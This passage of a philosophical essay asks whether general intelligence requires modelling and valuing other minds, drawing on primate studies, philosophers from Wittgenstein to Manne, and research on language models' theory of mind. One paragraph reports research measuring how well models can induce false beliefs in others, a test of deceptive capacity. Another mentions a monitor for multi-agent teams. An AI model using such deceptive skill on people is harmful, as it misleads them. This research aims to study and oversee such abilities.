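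Chimpanzees matched the children on physical problems but scored half as high on social ones. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the functional argument, because solving physical problems, at least at that level, doesn't require a human child's understanding of others.

### The dispute over brain size

Humphrey proposed testing his hypothesis by checking whether species with more complex societies are more intelligent. Most researchers have used brain size as a stand-in for intelligence and group size as a stand-in for social complexity, and for about twenty years the results seemed to support the hypothesis. Then *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, published in 2017, used a much larger sample of primates and accounted for body size and shared ancestry. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, and several measures of sociality did not predict brain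 size. *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, an account by one of the researchers, suggests that this is because fruit takes more intelligence to find and remove from its skin, and because it supplies more energy for running a large brain.

There is now evidence against the first reason. In *Smarter foragers do not forage smarter*, Hirsch, Kays and colleagues (2024) tracked 42 animals of four species on an island in Panama, all feeding mainly on fruit from the same kind of tree. The larger-brained monkeys did not take more efficient routes than the smaller-brained relatives of raccoons. Capuchin monkeys, which had the largest brains for their size, travelled the same distance as coatis, the raccoon relatives with the smallest, but spent 83 active minutes a day in the fruit trees compared with the coatis' 138.

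The second reason is compatible with Humphrey's hypothesis. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, argues that predators drive primates into larger groups, that larger groups require larger brains, and that fruit supplies the energy. Diet would then predict brain size even though the benefit of a large brain was social. He says the studies that found no link with group size had tested what limits brain size, not what selects for it. But his own analysis rests on 31 pairs of species, and Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022), in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, got a different result for group size using 128 species. In their model, doubling group size reduced brain size by 2.7% over the whole history of primates. More complex mating systems, however, generally went with larger brains, and eating leaves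 went with smaller ones. So sociality does seem to matter among primates, but group size may be a poor measure of it.

Beyond primates, the evidence is also mixed. Speechley, Ashton and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, combined 584 results from 103 studies and found that more social animals tend to have better cognition, whether researchers had measured brains or behaviour. Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish are the clearest exception. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrates for their body size, yet most live alone, and some eat their own kind. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, compared 79 species of these animals and found that those living in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, and that sociality made no difference.

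Brain size is a crude measure of cognitive ability, though *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* points out that both sides assume whole-brain volume is a good guide to it. *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind* examined theory of mind directly, and the more tolerant monkeys were not clearly better at it. Social life probably helped make primates intelligent, but octopuses suggest that it isn't the only way to get a large brain and flexible behaviour.

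### Davidson and Dreyfus

In papers such as *Rational Animals* (1982) and *The Second Person* (1992), the philosopher Donald Davidson defended the much stronger claim that a creature could not think at all if it had never interacted with another mind. He argued that to believe something, a creature has to grasp that beliefs can be mistaken, and that it can only get this idea by communicating with someone who responds to the same world and may disagree.

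Davidson also asked what makes a thought about one thing and not another. When a girl sees a cow, light travels from the cow to her eyes and nerves carry signals to her brain. The cow, the light and the signals all help cause her response, so why is it a response to the cow and not to the light or the signals? Davidson's answer, which he called triangulation, was that a second person is needed. If her brother also responds to the cow, and each notices the other's response, the cow is the point where the causes of their two responses meet.

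The best objection to Davidson is that one creature can do this alone. If an octopus sees a crab from the left, then from above, and then touches it, the crab is the common cause of all three perceptions. If the octopus grabs what looks like a crab and gets a pebble, it can correct its mistake without help. The philosopher Tyler Burge made a similar argument in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), noting that many animals perceive an object as keeping its size and shape while its image on the eye changes. Davidson could reply that correcting a mistake is different from having the concept of a mistake. That seems right, but it limits his conclusion to a sophisticated kind of thought, and an octopus can solve many problems without that kind of thought.

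Even if Davidson was right, a machine might meet his condition through past interactions with people, and could then work alone. Triangulation also doesn't require goodwill, since two rivals who both want to steal the same cow can do it.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, argued in a 1974 letter to The New York Review of Books that nobody could build intelligence one piece at a time. He compared two programs. One could hold a conversation about coloured blocks on a table. The other was supposed to understand a single episode of a children's story, but its author could not get it to work. Dreyfus thought the second program failed because a story involves owning, giving and wanting, and these ideas connect to everything else in human life, so no programmer can specify them separately. He wrote that a program that was brilliant with blocks but had no concept of wanting would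 be less intelligent than a "calculating idiot".

The philosopher Bernard Williams replied that Dreyfus had given no convincing reason why a fragment of human intelligence couldn't exist on its own. His stronger objection was to ask how the argument applied to simpler organisms, which behave intelligently without a human culture. A bee can find its way home without any concept of giving, and if its intelligence can exist without a human way of life, some machine's could too.

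Language models now translate well and can discuss children's stories, which were Dreyfus's examples, so he was wrong if he meant that no digital computer could do such things. But he had also said that it might be impossible to spell out notions like wanting as explicitly as programming required, and nobody did spell them out. The models learned from an enormous amount of human writing on all kinds of subjects at once, and became useful for arithmetic, cookery and condolence letters at the same time. This fits better with his view that the parts of human understanding depend on one another than with the hope of adding them one at a time.

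### Problems without people in them

The functional argument doesn't cover problems that involve no other agents, such as predicting how proteins fold. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which learned from known structures and sequences, predicts many of these shapes very accurately. It does this without a model of another mind, so not every hard problem requires one. But AlphaFold can do little else, so it doesn't show that general intelligence is possible without such a model.

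Chess involves another agent, but both players see the whole board, so neither has a false belief about where the queen is. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned chess by playing against itself. Its search models the opponent as replying roughly as well as AlphaZero would. This is a minimal model of an opponent who wants to win, and it leaves out everything particular to the person playing, such as his weakness for a certain trap. AlphaZero plays better than any human without that information. The guard's case is different because his behaviour depends on information that he has and others may lack.

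Mathematics is a more interesting test because it was long considered a high point of human intelligence, and in 2026 AI systems began to solve many of its open problems. A theorem about prime numbers is true whatever anyone believes, and a computer can check a formal proof without any information about who wrote it. Nothing in the subject matter therefore requires a machine to model minds.

The AI proofs would be a clear counterexample to the functional argument only if the systems had no model of other minds. Those built on language models probably do have one, or at least something that serves part of the same purpose. They learned from text written by people, and what people write depends on what they believe. To predict how a detective story continues, it helps to keep track of what the murderer thinks the detective knows. Even a proof in a textbook depends on its author's guess about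 what readers will find obvious. So a model may have picked up some ability to track beliefs while learning mathematics, whether or not it uses that ability when it proves a theorem. How well language models reason about beliefs is a separate question, which researchers test with stories much like the guard's.

A clearer case is AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. Its language model was trained from scratch on about 100 million examples that a computer had generated from random geometric diagrams, without any human proofs or stories. Combined with a program that draws logical consequences, it solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a human gold medallist. People designed the system and chose its rules, but nothing in its training would have led it to represent anyone's beliefs. A machine can therefore solve hard problems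 in one part of mathematics without a model of other minds. This result may not extend to other subjects, because elementary geometry has simple rules and a computer can generate endless practice problems for it.

When a team of AI agents works on one proof, each agent may also have to judge which results its colleagues already have and which they still need. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists failing to recognise what others need to know as one way such teams go wrong. It suggests having each agent bet on what the others will do next, so that a separate monitor can compare the bets with what happens. An agent that tracked only the mathematics would lose some of those bets, for the same reason that the program tracking the prize misjudged the guard. For example, it could lose a bet on a colleague who was working from a lemma that the rest of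 the team had already found to be false.

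## How language models reason about other minds

The false-belief task is the standard test of whether someone can track what others believe. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised it for young children in 1983. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the child has to say where she will look for it.

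To answer correctly, the child has to remember where Sally last saw the marble, notice that she did not see it move, and name the place where Sally thinks it is rather than where it really is. A child who tracks only the marble says "in the box". But a child who always names the first hiding place would be right without considering Sally's belief, so careful testers add a version in which Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble.

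Language models began to pass such tests a few years ago. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on forty new stories, written by an assistant who did not know what he hoped to find. It solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman then showed how easily an earlier model, GPT-3.5, went wrong. It could predict that a woman who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" will expect chocolate, but it often made the same prediction when the bag was transparent.

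These results left open whether a model that passes has learned to track beliefs or has only learned how such stories usually end. They also left open whether a model that can state what a person believes uses that information, either to predict what the person will do or to choose its own next move.

### More than familiar stories

Recall clearly explains some of the models' success. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small version of Meta's Llama 3, trained to follow instructions, got 68% of the stories right when the character was away while the object moved, but only 19% when he watched it move. The model seems to have learned that the answer to this kind of story is the first hiding place.

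In a larger comparison with people, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that some language models are somewhat sensitive to what characters know. They gave 192 short passages to 41 models that anyone can download, and compared the results with those of 613 people who each completed one passage. The passages ended with an unfinished sentence such as "John believes the book is in the". In half the passages the character had seen someone move the object, and in half he or she had not. What the character had seen reliably changed the predictions of 14 models. People were right 82.7% of the time, the best models 74.5%, and the average model 56.4%, which is little better than guessing.

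Larger models did better, with accuracy rising by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Trott and colleagues also found that both people and models are more likely to attribute a false belief to John when the sentence describes what he "thinks" than when it describes where he looks. This bias was no bigger in people than in many models, so people might have picked it up from language alone. But people were more sensitive than any model to what John had seen, so the language patterns these models had learned can't fully explain that sensitivity. All 41 models were fairly small, however, and the strongest systems do better on simple stories.

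de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested several of those stronger systems, including GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude. Nearly all got the ordinary Sally stories right. The researchers then wrote new stories using the seven kinds of change that Ullman had made, because the models might have seen his originals in training. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, writes "nike shoes" on it and then reads the label. Claude, answering without first working through the problem, said that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it pointed out that Jake had packed the box himself and changed its answer.

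The systems did well on five of the seven changes. They failed almost completely on the other two, and only GPT-5 got even half marks on one of them. In a story with one of these two changes, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. Claude called this a classic false-belief task and answered that Adu will look on the chest. This is apparently wrong because the flower is now on top of the suitcase, where Adu would see it as soon as he came in. De Haan and colleagues think the change is obvious only to someone who pictures the room.

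That mistake comes from recognising a type of story without checking the details. But a system that could only recall familiar stories would have failed on the other five changes too. People also sometimes fail on altered versions, so a failure doesn't show that a model lacks an ability every person has.

Models that process images also have an uneven record. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine of them a task in which a director asks for an object but cannot see everything the participant sees. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models relied on their own view in 78% of trials, as young children tend to. In a second task, the models described animated triangles that move as if interacting, for example as if one were coaxing the other. Their descriptions attributed less intention to the triangles than most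 adults' do. No model was the closest to typical adults on both tasks.

These scores would be hard to explain if awareness of other minds were a single thing that a system either has or lacks. Anyone who claims that intelligence requires this awareness therefore needs to say how much, and in which situations.

### From stating a belief to using it

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) criticises classic tests like the Sally story because the respondent only watches, while people also use their understanding of others to teach, persuade and cooperate. The swindler who telephoned the widower, for example, had to predict what the man believed and also change it.

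Some models can tell what a person believes but fail to predict what she will do as a result. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) used stories with separate questions about what a person knows and what she will do. In a case like that of Mary and the mouldy crisps, the model would also have to predict whether she will pay for the can or complain. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.4% of the questions about knowledge correctly but only 28.9% of those about behaviour, where guessing between the two answers would have given about 50%. The model was probably predicting what someone who knew the facts would do.

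Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised its score on behaviour to 63.2%, so the model could often make the inference but did not make it unprompted. The reminder did not close the gap completely, and the gap was much smaller in another set of stories. Worked examples raised the same model's score on behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%.

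In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models to change what characters believe. Each task gave the model a goal, such as making Liam believe Ava is in the break room when she is somewhere else. The model could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it could not tell them anything, so it had to control what each character saw. Six models attempted 600 tasks, and 40 people split the same tasks between them, dragging figures around a screen.

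GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants, although the setting (a hospital or a wedding, for example) affected its results more than theirs. When the false-belief tasks were turned into questions about a finished story, GPT-5 did about as well as when it had to act, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did far better than when it had to act. The gap between stating what someone believes and using that knowledge may therefore be a weakness of particular models, and it can shrink as models improve.

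All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs in others than false ones. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for AI safety. It is weak evidence, because producing a false belief is a harder task that requires hiding something. The results measure how well a model can deceive when asked, so they don't show whether it would choose to.

Games with money or points at stake test whether a model can use its understanding of an opponent over many rounds. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 2,099 runs of various models and 251 people play against computer opponents. In one game, the player is an employee who decides whether to work or shirk, while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer learns from the employee's past choices, so a good player has to consider what the employer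 expects. GPT-5 earned about as much as people. GPT-4.1 earned much less, but it caught up when it was instructed to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

Asking for predictions also raised the earnings of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, from 14.2 to 22.4 points a round, even though its predictions were worse than chance. The instruction may have helped partly by making the models vary their choices, since groups that switched more often also tended to earn more. In the second game, a form of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted to simple and sophisticated opponents better than people did.

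Cooperation can be harder, because each player has to keep its own knowledge apart from its partner's. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose one plays a baker and the other a sailor, and the words are "flour", "anchor", "biscuit" and "house". If each knows the other's job, "biscuit" suits both, since sailors ate ship's biscuit. If only the baker knows the other's job, both should choose "anchor", because the sailor has no reason to think of baking. If neither knows, they should choose "house", which has nothing to do with either job.

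Gemini 3.1 Pro coordinated almost perfectly in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's job, even Gemini struggled unless it was instructed to think about what its partner knew. Most of the 14 models did badly whenever one or both players lacked information, usually because they treated their own information as shared with their partner.

These results are useful evidence for the functional argument, which holds that a general intelligence must represent what others believe. The models lost points specifically because they misjudged what a partner knew, so better problem-solving on these tasks requires better modelling of others. The results don't answer the separability objection, however, because none of these games requires a model to value its partner.

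### Whether the ability has its own machinery

A model might track others' beliefs with parts used only for that, or with parts it also uses for many other kinds of problem. If the parts are separate, a developer might be able to remove them and leave the model's other problem-solving intact, as the separability objection suggests. If they are shared, anything that reasons well in general may already have much of the ability.

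*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early study, from 2024, in which researchers used the internal activity of two small models to read separately what a character believed and what was true in the story. The result gave some hope of finding mechanisms reserved for reasoning about minds. It showed that the models distinguish belief from fact, but not whether they use such mechanisms to do so.

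In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (November 2026), Sahin, Webb and Frankland tested this by comparing beliefs with two things that have no mind. A photograph of a food truck goes out of date when the truck moves, just as a person's belief about its location does. A copy of a list in a Python program also goes out of date when someone changes the original.

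| | The record is out of date | The record is up to date |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | Alice leaves before Bob moves the truck | Alice watches Bob move the truck |
| **Photograph** | A photographer takes the picture before Bob moves the truck | A photographer takes the picture after Bob moves the truck |
| **Python** | *b* is a separate copy of list *a*, and then *a* changes | *b* is a second name for list *a*, and then *a* changes |

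The researchers mainly studied Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a model with 1,920 attention heads. An attention head is a small component that brings information from earlier words to the point where the model is producing its next word. The researchers ran the model on two nearly identical prompts, such as one in which Alice leaves early and one in which she watches. They then inserted one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much this changed the model's answer. They repeated this for every head to find which ones affected the answer and by how much.

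Two largely separate groups of attention heads mattered. One, in the middle to later layers, signals whether a record still matches the world. The other, mostly in even later layers, retrieves the answer. If Alice leaves early, the signal directs the second group to Elm Avenue, where she last saw the truck. Otherwise, it directs the group to Juniper Lane, where the truck is now.

The map for out-of-date beliefs closely resembled the maps for the other two tasks. It correlated at 0.90 with the Python map and 0.76 with the photograph map. By this measure, the model handled Alice's belief more like a copied Python list than like a photograph.

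Similar maps could still reflect different signals, so Sahin and colleagues also moved the signal from one task to another. They calculated how the activity of 22 heads differed between out-of-date and up-to-date photographs, and added that difference while the model answered questions about beliefs. This shifted the answers 111% as far as the signal from beliefs did, and the signal from Python shifted them 75% as far. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, where the signal from beliefs had only 36% of the effect of Python's own signal on Python problems. The tasks therefore share much of their machinery, but probably not all of it.

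This differs from a common account of the human brain, in which one region responds more to false beliefs than to out-of-date photographs, although researchers dispute how specialized that region is. Sahin and colleagues warn that they studied only two models and short, regular stories, and that other parts of the models might process only beliefs. The researchers did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

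Other work supports the idea of shared machinery. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models stored believed and real colours in the same way, and a separate signal, located where the question appears, determined which colour they reported. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), the same researchers found that much the same kind of signal selects between reality and a belief, a portrait, a film, the past or a hypothetical case. An intervention trained on one of these largely worked on the others.

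*Mechanist* (2026) may be consistent with this, even though it reports specific "belief heads" in a family of small models. These heads developed during training along with the models' skill at belief problems, and switching them off reduced that skill, but they may matter for other things too. Sahin and colleagues could also have called their heads belief heads if they had tested only beliefs.

Some evidence also suggests that models' social abilities share something beyond general skill with language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) compared 48 models on theory of mind and on understanding non-literal language. Scores on the two correlated at 0.68, and theory of mind predicted understanding of non-literal language better than tests of grammar and simple inference did. The machinery models use to reason about beliefs might therefore be shared more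 with other social tasks than with tasks in general. However, both social skills could also depend on another general ability, such as keeping track of a long story.

Wu and colleagues studied how language models reason about other minds by altering the models' parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts. They estimated which parameters mattered most for false-belief problems, excluded those that also mattered most for predicting ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value. In most models they changed at most a few parameters in every 100,000. Llama 3 8B's average score on eight kinds of theory-of-mind problem fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 66.9% to 43.4%. Changing randomly chosen parameters had no such effect.

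Changing the parameters also made most of the models worse at repeating a passage accurately and at a broad test of academic knowledge, even though Wu and colleagues had chosen the parameters to spare general language ability. They trace this to the way most language models record word order, which the changes disrupted. Without an accurate record, a model can hardly work out what Sally saw in a story. Jamba, which records word order differently, improved slightly, from 61.8% to 63.4%.

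These figures probably exaggerate the usual effect, because Wu and colleagues tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that hurt theory of mind most. Even with that selection, the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B had almost the same average before and after the damage, and its score on one kind of false-belief problem rose from 18.5% to 54.5%. And if one change harms two abilities, they could still be separate abilities that both depend on what was damaged.

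The damage, together with the experiments on photographs and code, still makes it unlikely that a developer could cleanly remove belief tracking from these models. This supports one part of the necessity claim, because a language model that gets good enough at general reasoning will probably be able to track beliefs to some extent, whether or not anyone wants it to. But the same evidence makes belief tracking look like less of an achievement, since knowing that Alice's information is out of date may take little more than knowing that a list is out of date. Someone who thinks intelligence requires awareness of Alice as a person has good reason to ask for more than belief tracking.

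Shared machinery is a problem for the separability objection only if "awareness of other minds" means modelling them, because developers may be unable to build a capable language model that can't do this at all. It doesn't undermine the objection's point about caring. The attention heads that signal an out-of-date belief do much the same for an out-of-date list, and their activity doesn't show whether anything else in the model treats Alice as mattering more than the list.

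### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

Developers have made language models much better at mathematics and programming by training them to write out their reasoning before they answer. If theory of mind depends on general reasoning, the same training should improve it too. Two studies from early 2026 have conflicting results on whether it does.

De Haan and colleagues found that reasoning helps, though Claude was the only system on which they could switch it off. Excluding two changes that Claude failed to handle with or without reasoning, it scored 100% on the altered stories with reasoning and 70% without. The comparison used only ten stories, so a few lucky answers could account for much of the difference. They conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding an answer it could already reach, but doesn't give it a new kind of theory of mind. Claude's correction about the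 shoe box fits this conclusion.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with four non-reasoning models on three larger sets of problems. The reasoning models did better on one set, worse on another, and had mixed results on the third, which includes beliefs about beliefs up to four levels deep. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on that third set at its lowest reasoning-effort setting and 69.3% at its highest. DeepSeek-R1 improved markedly when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that it had been comparing the options instead of working through the story.

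Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation harms theory of mind and that progress in mathematics and code does not fully carry over to it. If they are right, their findings support the separability objection, because a machine could keep improving at formal problems while its understanding of other people lagged behind.

But some of the failures may have a simpler explanation, which is that the models ran out of room to finish their answers. Where they could adjust the setting, the researchers limited each response to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on the hardest set cluster at that length. The limit could also explain why o3 did worse when it reasoned more, and why Qwen3-8B's score rose from 48.1% to 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning early and made it answer.

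The two studies also used different kinds of problem. In a short story with a catch, such as Jake's shoe box, a model needs to notice one detail that rules out the obvious answer, and a second look helps. A story about what one person thinks another thinks a third believes gives the model many more chances to make a mistake. A person following such a story might benefit more from pencil and paper than from more time to think. Repeating the test without a length limit would show how much of the difference remains.

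## Whether recognising another mind means valuing it

A language model may track Alice's beliefs with much the same machinery it uses to track a list in a computer program. A defender of the necessity claim can say that such a model hasn't recognised Alice at all, because fully perceiving someone as a subject with her own point of view already includes seeing that her life matters. If that is right, awareness of other minds can't be separated from awareness of the value of life, and anyone who models other people without valuing them has failed to perceive something about them.

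Philosophers have argued in very different ways that recognising another mind means valuing it. Some describe a person who doesn't value others as cold, while other philosophers describe such a person as inconsistent. Coldness and inconsistency are both different from failing to perceive something, and a machine might have any one of these three faults without the other two.

### Wittgenstein and Cavell

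In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considers someone who says of a friend, "I believe he is not an automaton." He thinks this ordinarily makes no sense, because nobody holds it as an opinion. He writes, "My attitude towards him is an attitude towards a soul." Säätelä explains in *Human Beings and Automatons* that people can state an opinion in words and drop it without changing much else about themselves, whereas an attitude shows in how they react. Someone who sees a friend shut her fingers in a drawer winces without first inferring from her movements that she is in pain.

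Wittgenstein suggests looking at some children in the street and telling yourself that they are mere automatons. He expects the words either to become meaningless or to produce an uncanny feeling, and he doubts that anyone could hold on to the idea while dealing with people as usual.

If Wittgenstein is right, recognising people involves reacting to them, and concern consists partly of such reactions. But this is an awkward basis for saying that an indifferent observer has missed something, because he could see how an opinion might be wrong, but not how an attitude could be. His student Norman Malcolm reported that Wittgenstein described in lectures a tribe whose members regard their slaves as automatons, although the slaves have human bodies and speak the same language as their masters. When a slave screams from a mortal injury, the masters are no more horrified than if the ceiling had fallen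 on a printing press. Malcolm concluded that the masters differ from other people in attitude, not in what they believe or expect.

Säätelä doubts that this example would stay intelligible if anyone filled in its details, such as whether a master takes offence when a slave answers back. He agrees that the masters lack something, but says it isn't information. One could say the same about an indifferent machine, but that would give up the claim that the machine has missed a fact.

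In *Knowing and Acknowledging*, an essay from 1969, the American philosopher Stanley Cavell discusses the sceptic who says that nobody can know another person's pain because nobody else can feel it. Cavell answers that people usually say "I know you're in pain" to express sympathy, not to report certainty. Someone who is certain that a friend is suffering but doesn't even say so has failed her, and more evidence wouldn't put that right. Cavell calls what is missing acknowledgment. In a later passage, which *Passing Judgment, Conceding Perfection* quotes, he writes that acknowledgment goes beyond knowledge because it calls on him "to do something in the light of it".

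*Living our Skepticism of Others through Film* (2016) explains that Cavell thinks the question of acknowledgment comes up whenever people meet, whether they choose it or not. A nurse who walks past a groaning man has therefore still responded to him, though coldly.

But the nurse knows that the man is in pain. Nobody would call her callous if she didn't. So Cavell seems to have separated recognising a mind from valuing it, while the argument requires that recognising a mind include valuing it. He does hesitate, adding that people perhaps don't fully possess knowledge they never express, but the argument requires this to be certain.

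### Levinas and Hegel

Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who lost most of his family in the Holocaust, made the face of the other person the starting point of ethics. In *Totality and Infinity* (1961), the face is another person as someone who speaks to you and whom you can never fully fit into your plans or theories. The first thing the face expresses is "you shall not commit murder". Levinas didn't mean physical features, and he once told an interviewer that the best way to encounter someone is not even to notice the colour of his eyes.

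Levinas's account of the face supports the argument less than it seems to, because he didn't think that meeting a face was a way of finding something out. In his view, knowledge tends to turn another person into one more item in the knower's world, so a machine that learned more about a widow would get no closer to her face. He also knew that the face's commandment not to kill doesn't physically stop anybody. He wrote that another person is the only being one can wish to kill, since only another person is entirely beyond one's power. In his account, a murderer has met the face and defied it, so the murderer's fault isn't a failure to perceive enough.

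In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), G. W. F. Hegel holds that a being becomes fully conscious of itself only when another self-conscious being recognises it. When two such beings meet, each wants the other to recognise it as free and not merely as an animal attached to life. Their relationship therefore starts with a fight to the death, in which each tries to prove its freedom by risking its own life and trying to kill the other.

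In Hegel's account of two people fighting for recognition, if one dies, the survivor gains nothing, because a corpse can't recognise anyone. If one gives in out of fear, he becomes the bondsman and the winner becomes his lord. But the lord is no better off, because recognition has to be mutual to be satisfying, and he doesn't regard the bondsman as an equal. The bondsman has feared losing his whole existence, and he sees his own mind at work in the things he makes, so he eventually understands himself better than the lord does.

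Hegel gives a reason why a self-conscious being might need other minds to be alive and free. But in his story of the lord and bondsman, the two fight because each already understands that the other is self-conscious. The lord spares the bondsman for the sake of his own standing, without valuing the man's life for the man's sake. Mutual recognition would be better, but in Hegel's story it becomes possible because domination fails, not because either man sees the other more clearly.

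### Nagel's argument for altruism

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that people who see no reason to help others are inconsistent. *Nagel's Internalism* gives his definition of pure altruism as the direct influence of one person's interest on another person's actions, simply because that interest is itself a reason to act. Nagel models his argument on the everyday question "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Most people would resent it as well as dislike it, and resenting it involves thinking that the other person had a reason to stop.

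Suppose that a woman called Ines has caught her hand in a car door. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Ines judges that her pain is a reason to get the door open.
2. In making that judgment, she accepts a justification for doing something or wanting it to happen.
3. Ines thinks of herself as one person among others who are equally real.
4. So whatever she judges about herself as "I", she must be able to judge, with the same content, about herself as merely "someone".
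5. The judgment about "someone" must therefore also include a justification for wanting the door open. It doesn't mention who is making it, so it holds for everybody.
6. Nothing in the judgment depends on whose hand it is, so a stranger's trapped hand gives Ines a reason to open the door.

Nagel thought that anyone who refuses the conclusion is committed to a kind of solipsism. Ines may say that other people are real, but when she decides what to do, she treats only her own pain as real. Christine Korsgaard's *The Reasons We Can Share* (1993) states the result in terms of value, as the claim that if something is good for Ines, everyone must regard her having it as good absolutely.

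This would be the most useful version for defenders of the necessity claim, because it relies on neither sympathy nor religion. Its weak point is the fifth step. An egoist can accept that other people are as real as she is, and judge impersonally that everyone has a reason to relieve their own pain. On that judgment, the stranger has a reason to open the door, but Ines does not. Similarly, a chess player can see that her opponent has a good reason to move his bishop and still hope that he doesn't. Nagel would answer that the egoist's impersonal judgment no longer includes a justification for wanting the door open. That is true, but the egoist can reply that the justification came from the pain being hers, not from her being real.

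Other philosophers have mostly found the argument unconvincing. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, argues that any argument of its kind must fail. Nagel himself gave up the original argument, although William Thomas tries to revive it in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest*. Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examines several arguments found in Nagel's work and concludes that all but one "fail utterly". The exception, which he thinks has some force, is simpler. When he attends to his own pain, he seems to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being his, though only a being that has felt pain can check this for itself.

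### Cruelty that depends on recognition

In *Humanism: A Critique*, Manne (2016) argues that people can recognise others as fellow human beings, with minds like their own, and still treat them cruelly. She rejects the common view, which she calls humanism, that cruelty comes from a failure to recognise the victim in this way. She accepts that recognition tends to produce sympathy. But anyone who could be your friend could also be your rival or betray you, and anyone with a mind can despise you. Seeing people in these ways produces hostile motives, which can outweigh the sympathy or even cancel it.

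In 2014, a man killed six people in Isla Vista, California, after recording a video in which he promised to punish the women of a university sorority for preferring other men. He hated the women because they had minds of their own and had not chosen him. As Manne points out, his grievance made sense only if they had preferences and could have loved him. He also spoke to them directly in the video.

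War propaganda looks like a better case for humanism, but Manne doubts that Soviet soldiers believed theirs very deeply. A Soviet pamphlet of 1942, which went to more than a million soldiers, opened by stating that the Germans were not human beings. The Soviet political department said that a soldier who truly hated the enemy would be too repulsed to have sex with a German woman. Soviet soldiers went on to rape at least two million women. Manne's reason for doubt is that mass rapes are typically vengeful, and people take revenge on other people.

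Cavell thought much the same about slaveowners. David Livingstone Smith's *Real Dehumanization* (2025) quotes Cavell's observation that a slaveowner may say his slaves aren't human, but he doesn't go to great lengths to convert his horses to Christianity.

Manne also reinterprets some cases in which recognition seems to have prevented cruelty. During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, partly because the man was so visibly a fellow creature. Manne suggests that the man also looked ridiculous, and that it is hard to keep seeing anyone so helpless as an enemy. In *Huckleberry Finn*, Huck recognises all along that the runaway slave Jim is human, and he understands Jim's hopes for his family. But he resents those hopes and sets off to turn Jim in, changing his mind only when Jim calls him the best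 friend he has ever had. Manne thinks that the change in both cases was in the relationship.

In a 2026 article, Manne traces misogynistic cruelty to the belief that certain women are wrongdoers, to some men's sense of entitlement, and to the sense that women who threaten such men don't matter. The last of these is close to the separability objection, because a man can know that a woman has a mind and still think it doesn't matter.

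### Whether cruel people see only part of a person

The natural reply is that cruel people recognise their victims only in part. The philosopher Raimond Gaita describes a woman who had recently lost a child and was watching a documentary about the Vietnam War. When a Vietnamese mother appeared who had also lost a child, the woman leaned forward to listen, then leaned back and said, "But it is different for them. They can simply have more." She knew the mother was human, but she didn't think the mother's grief could be as deep as her own.

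This kind of case supports the argument best, because the woman is wrong about another person's mind and the same mistake makes her treat a child as replaceable. Even if she was half aware of the truth and protecting herself from it, as Manne suggests she may have been, there was still something she didn't want to see.

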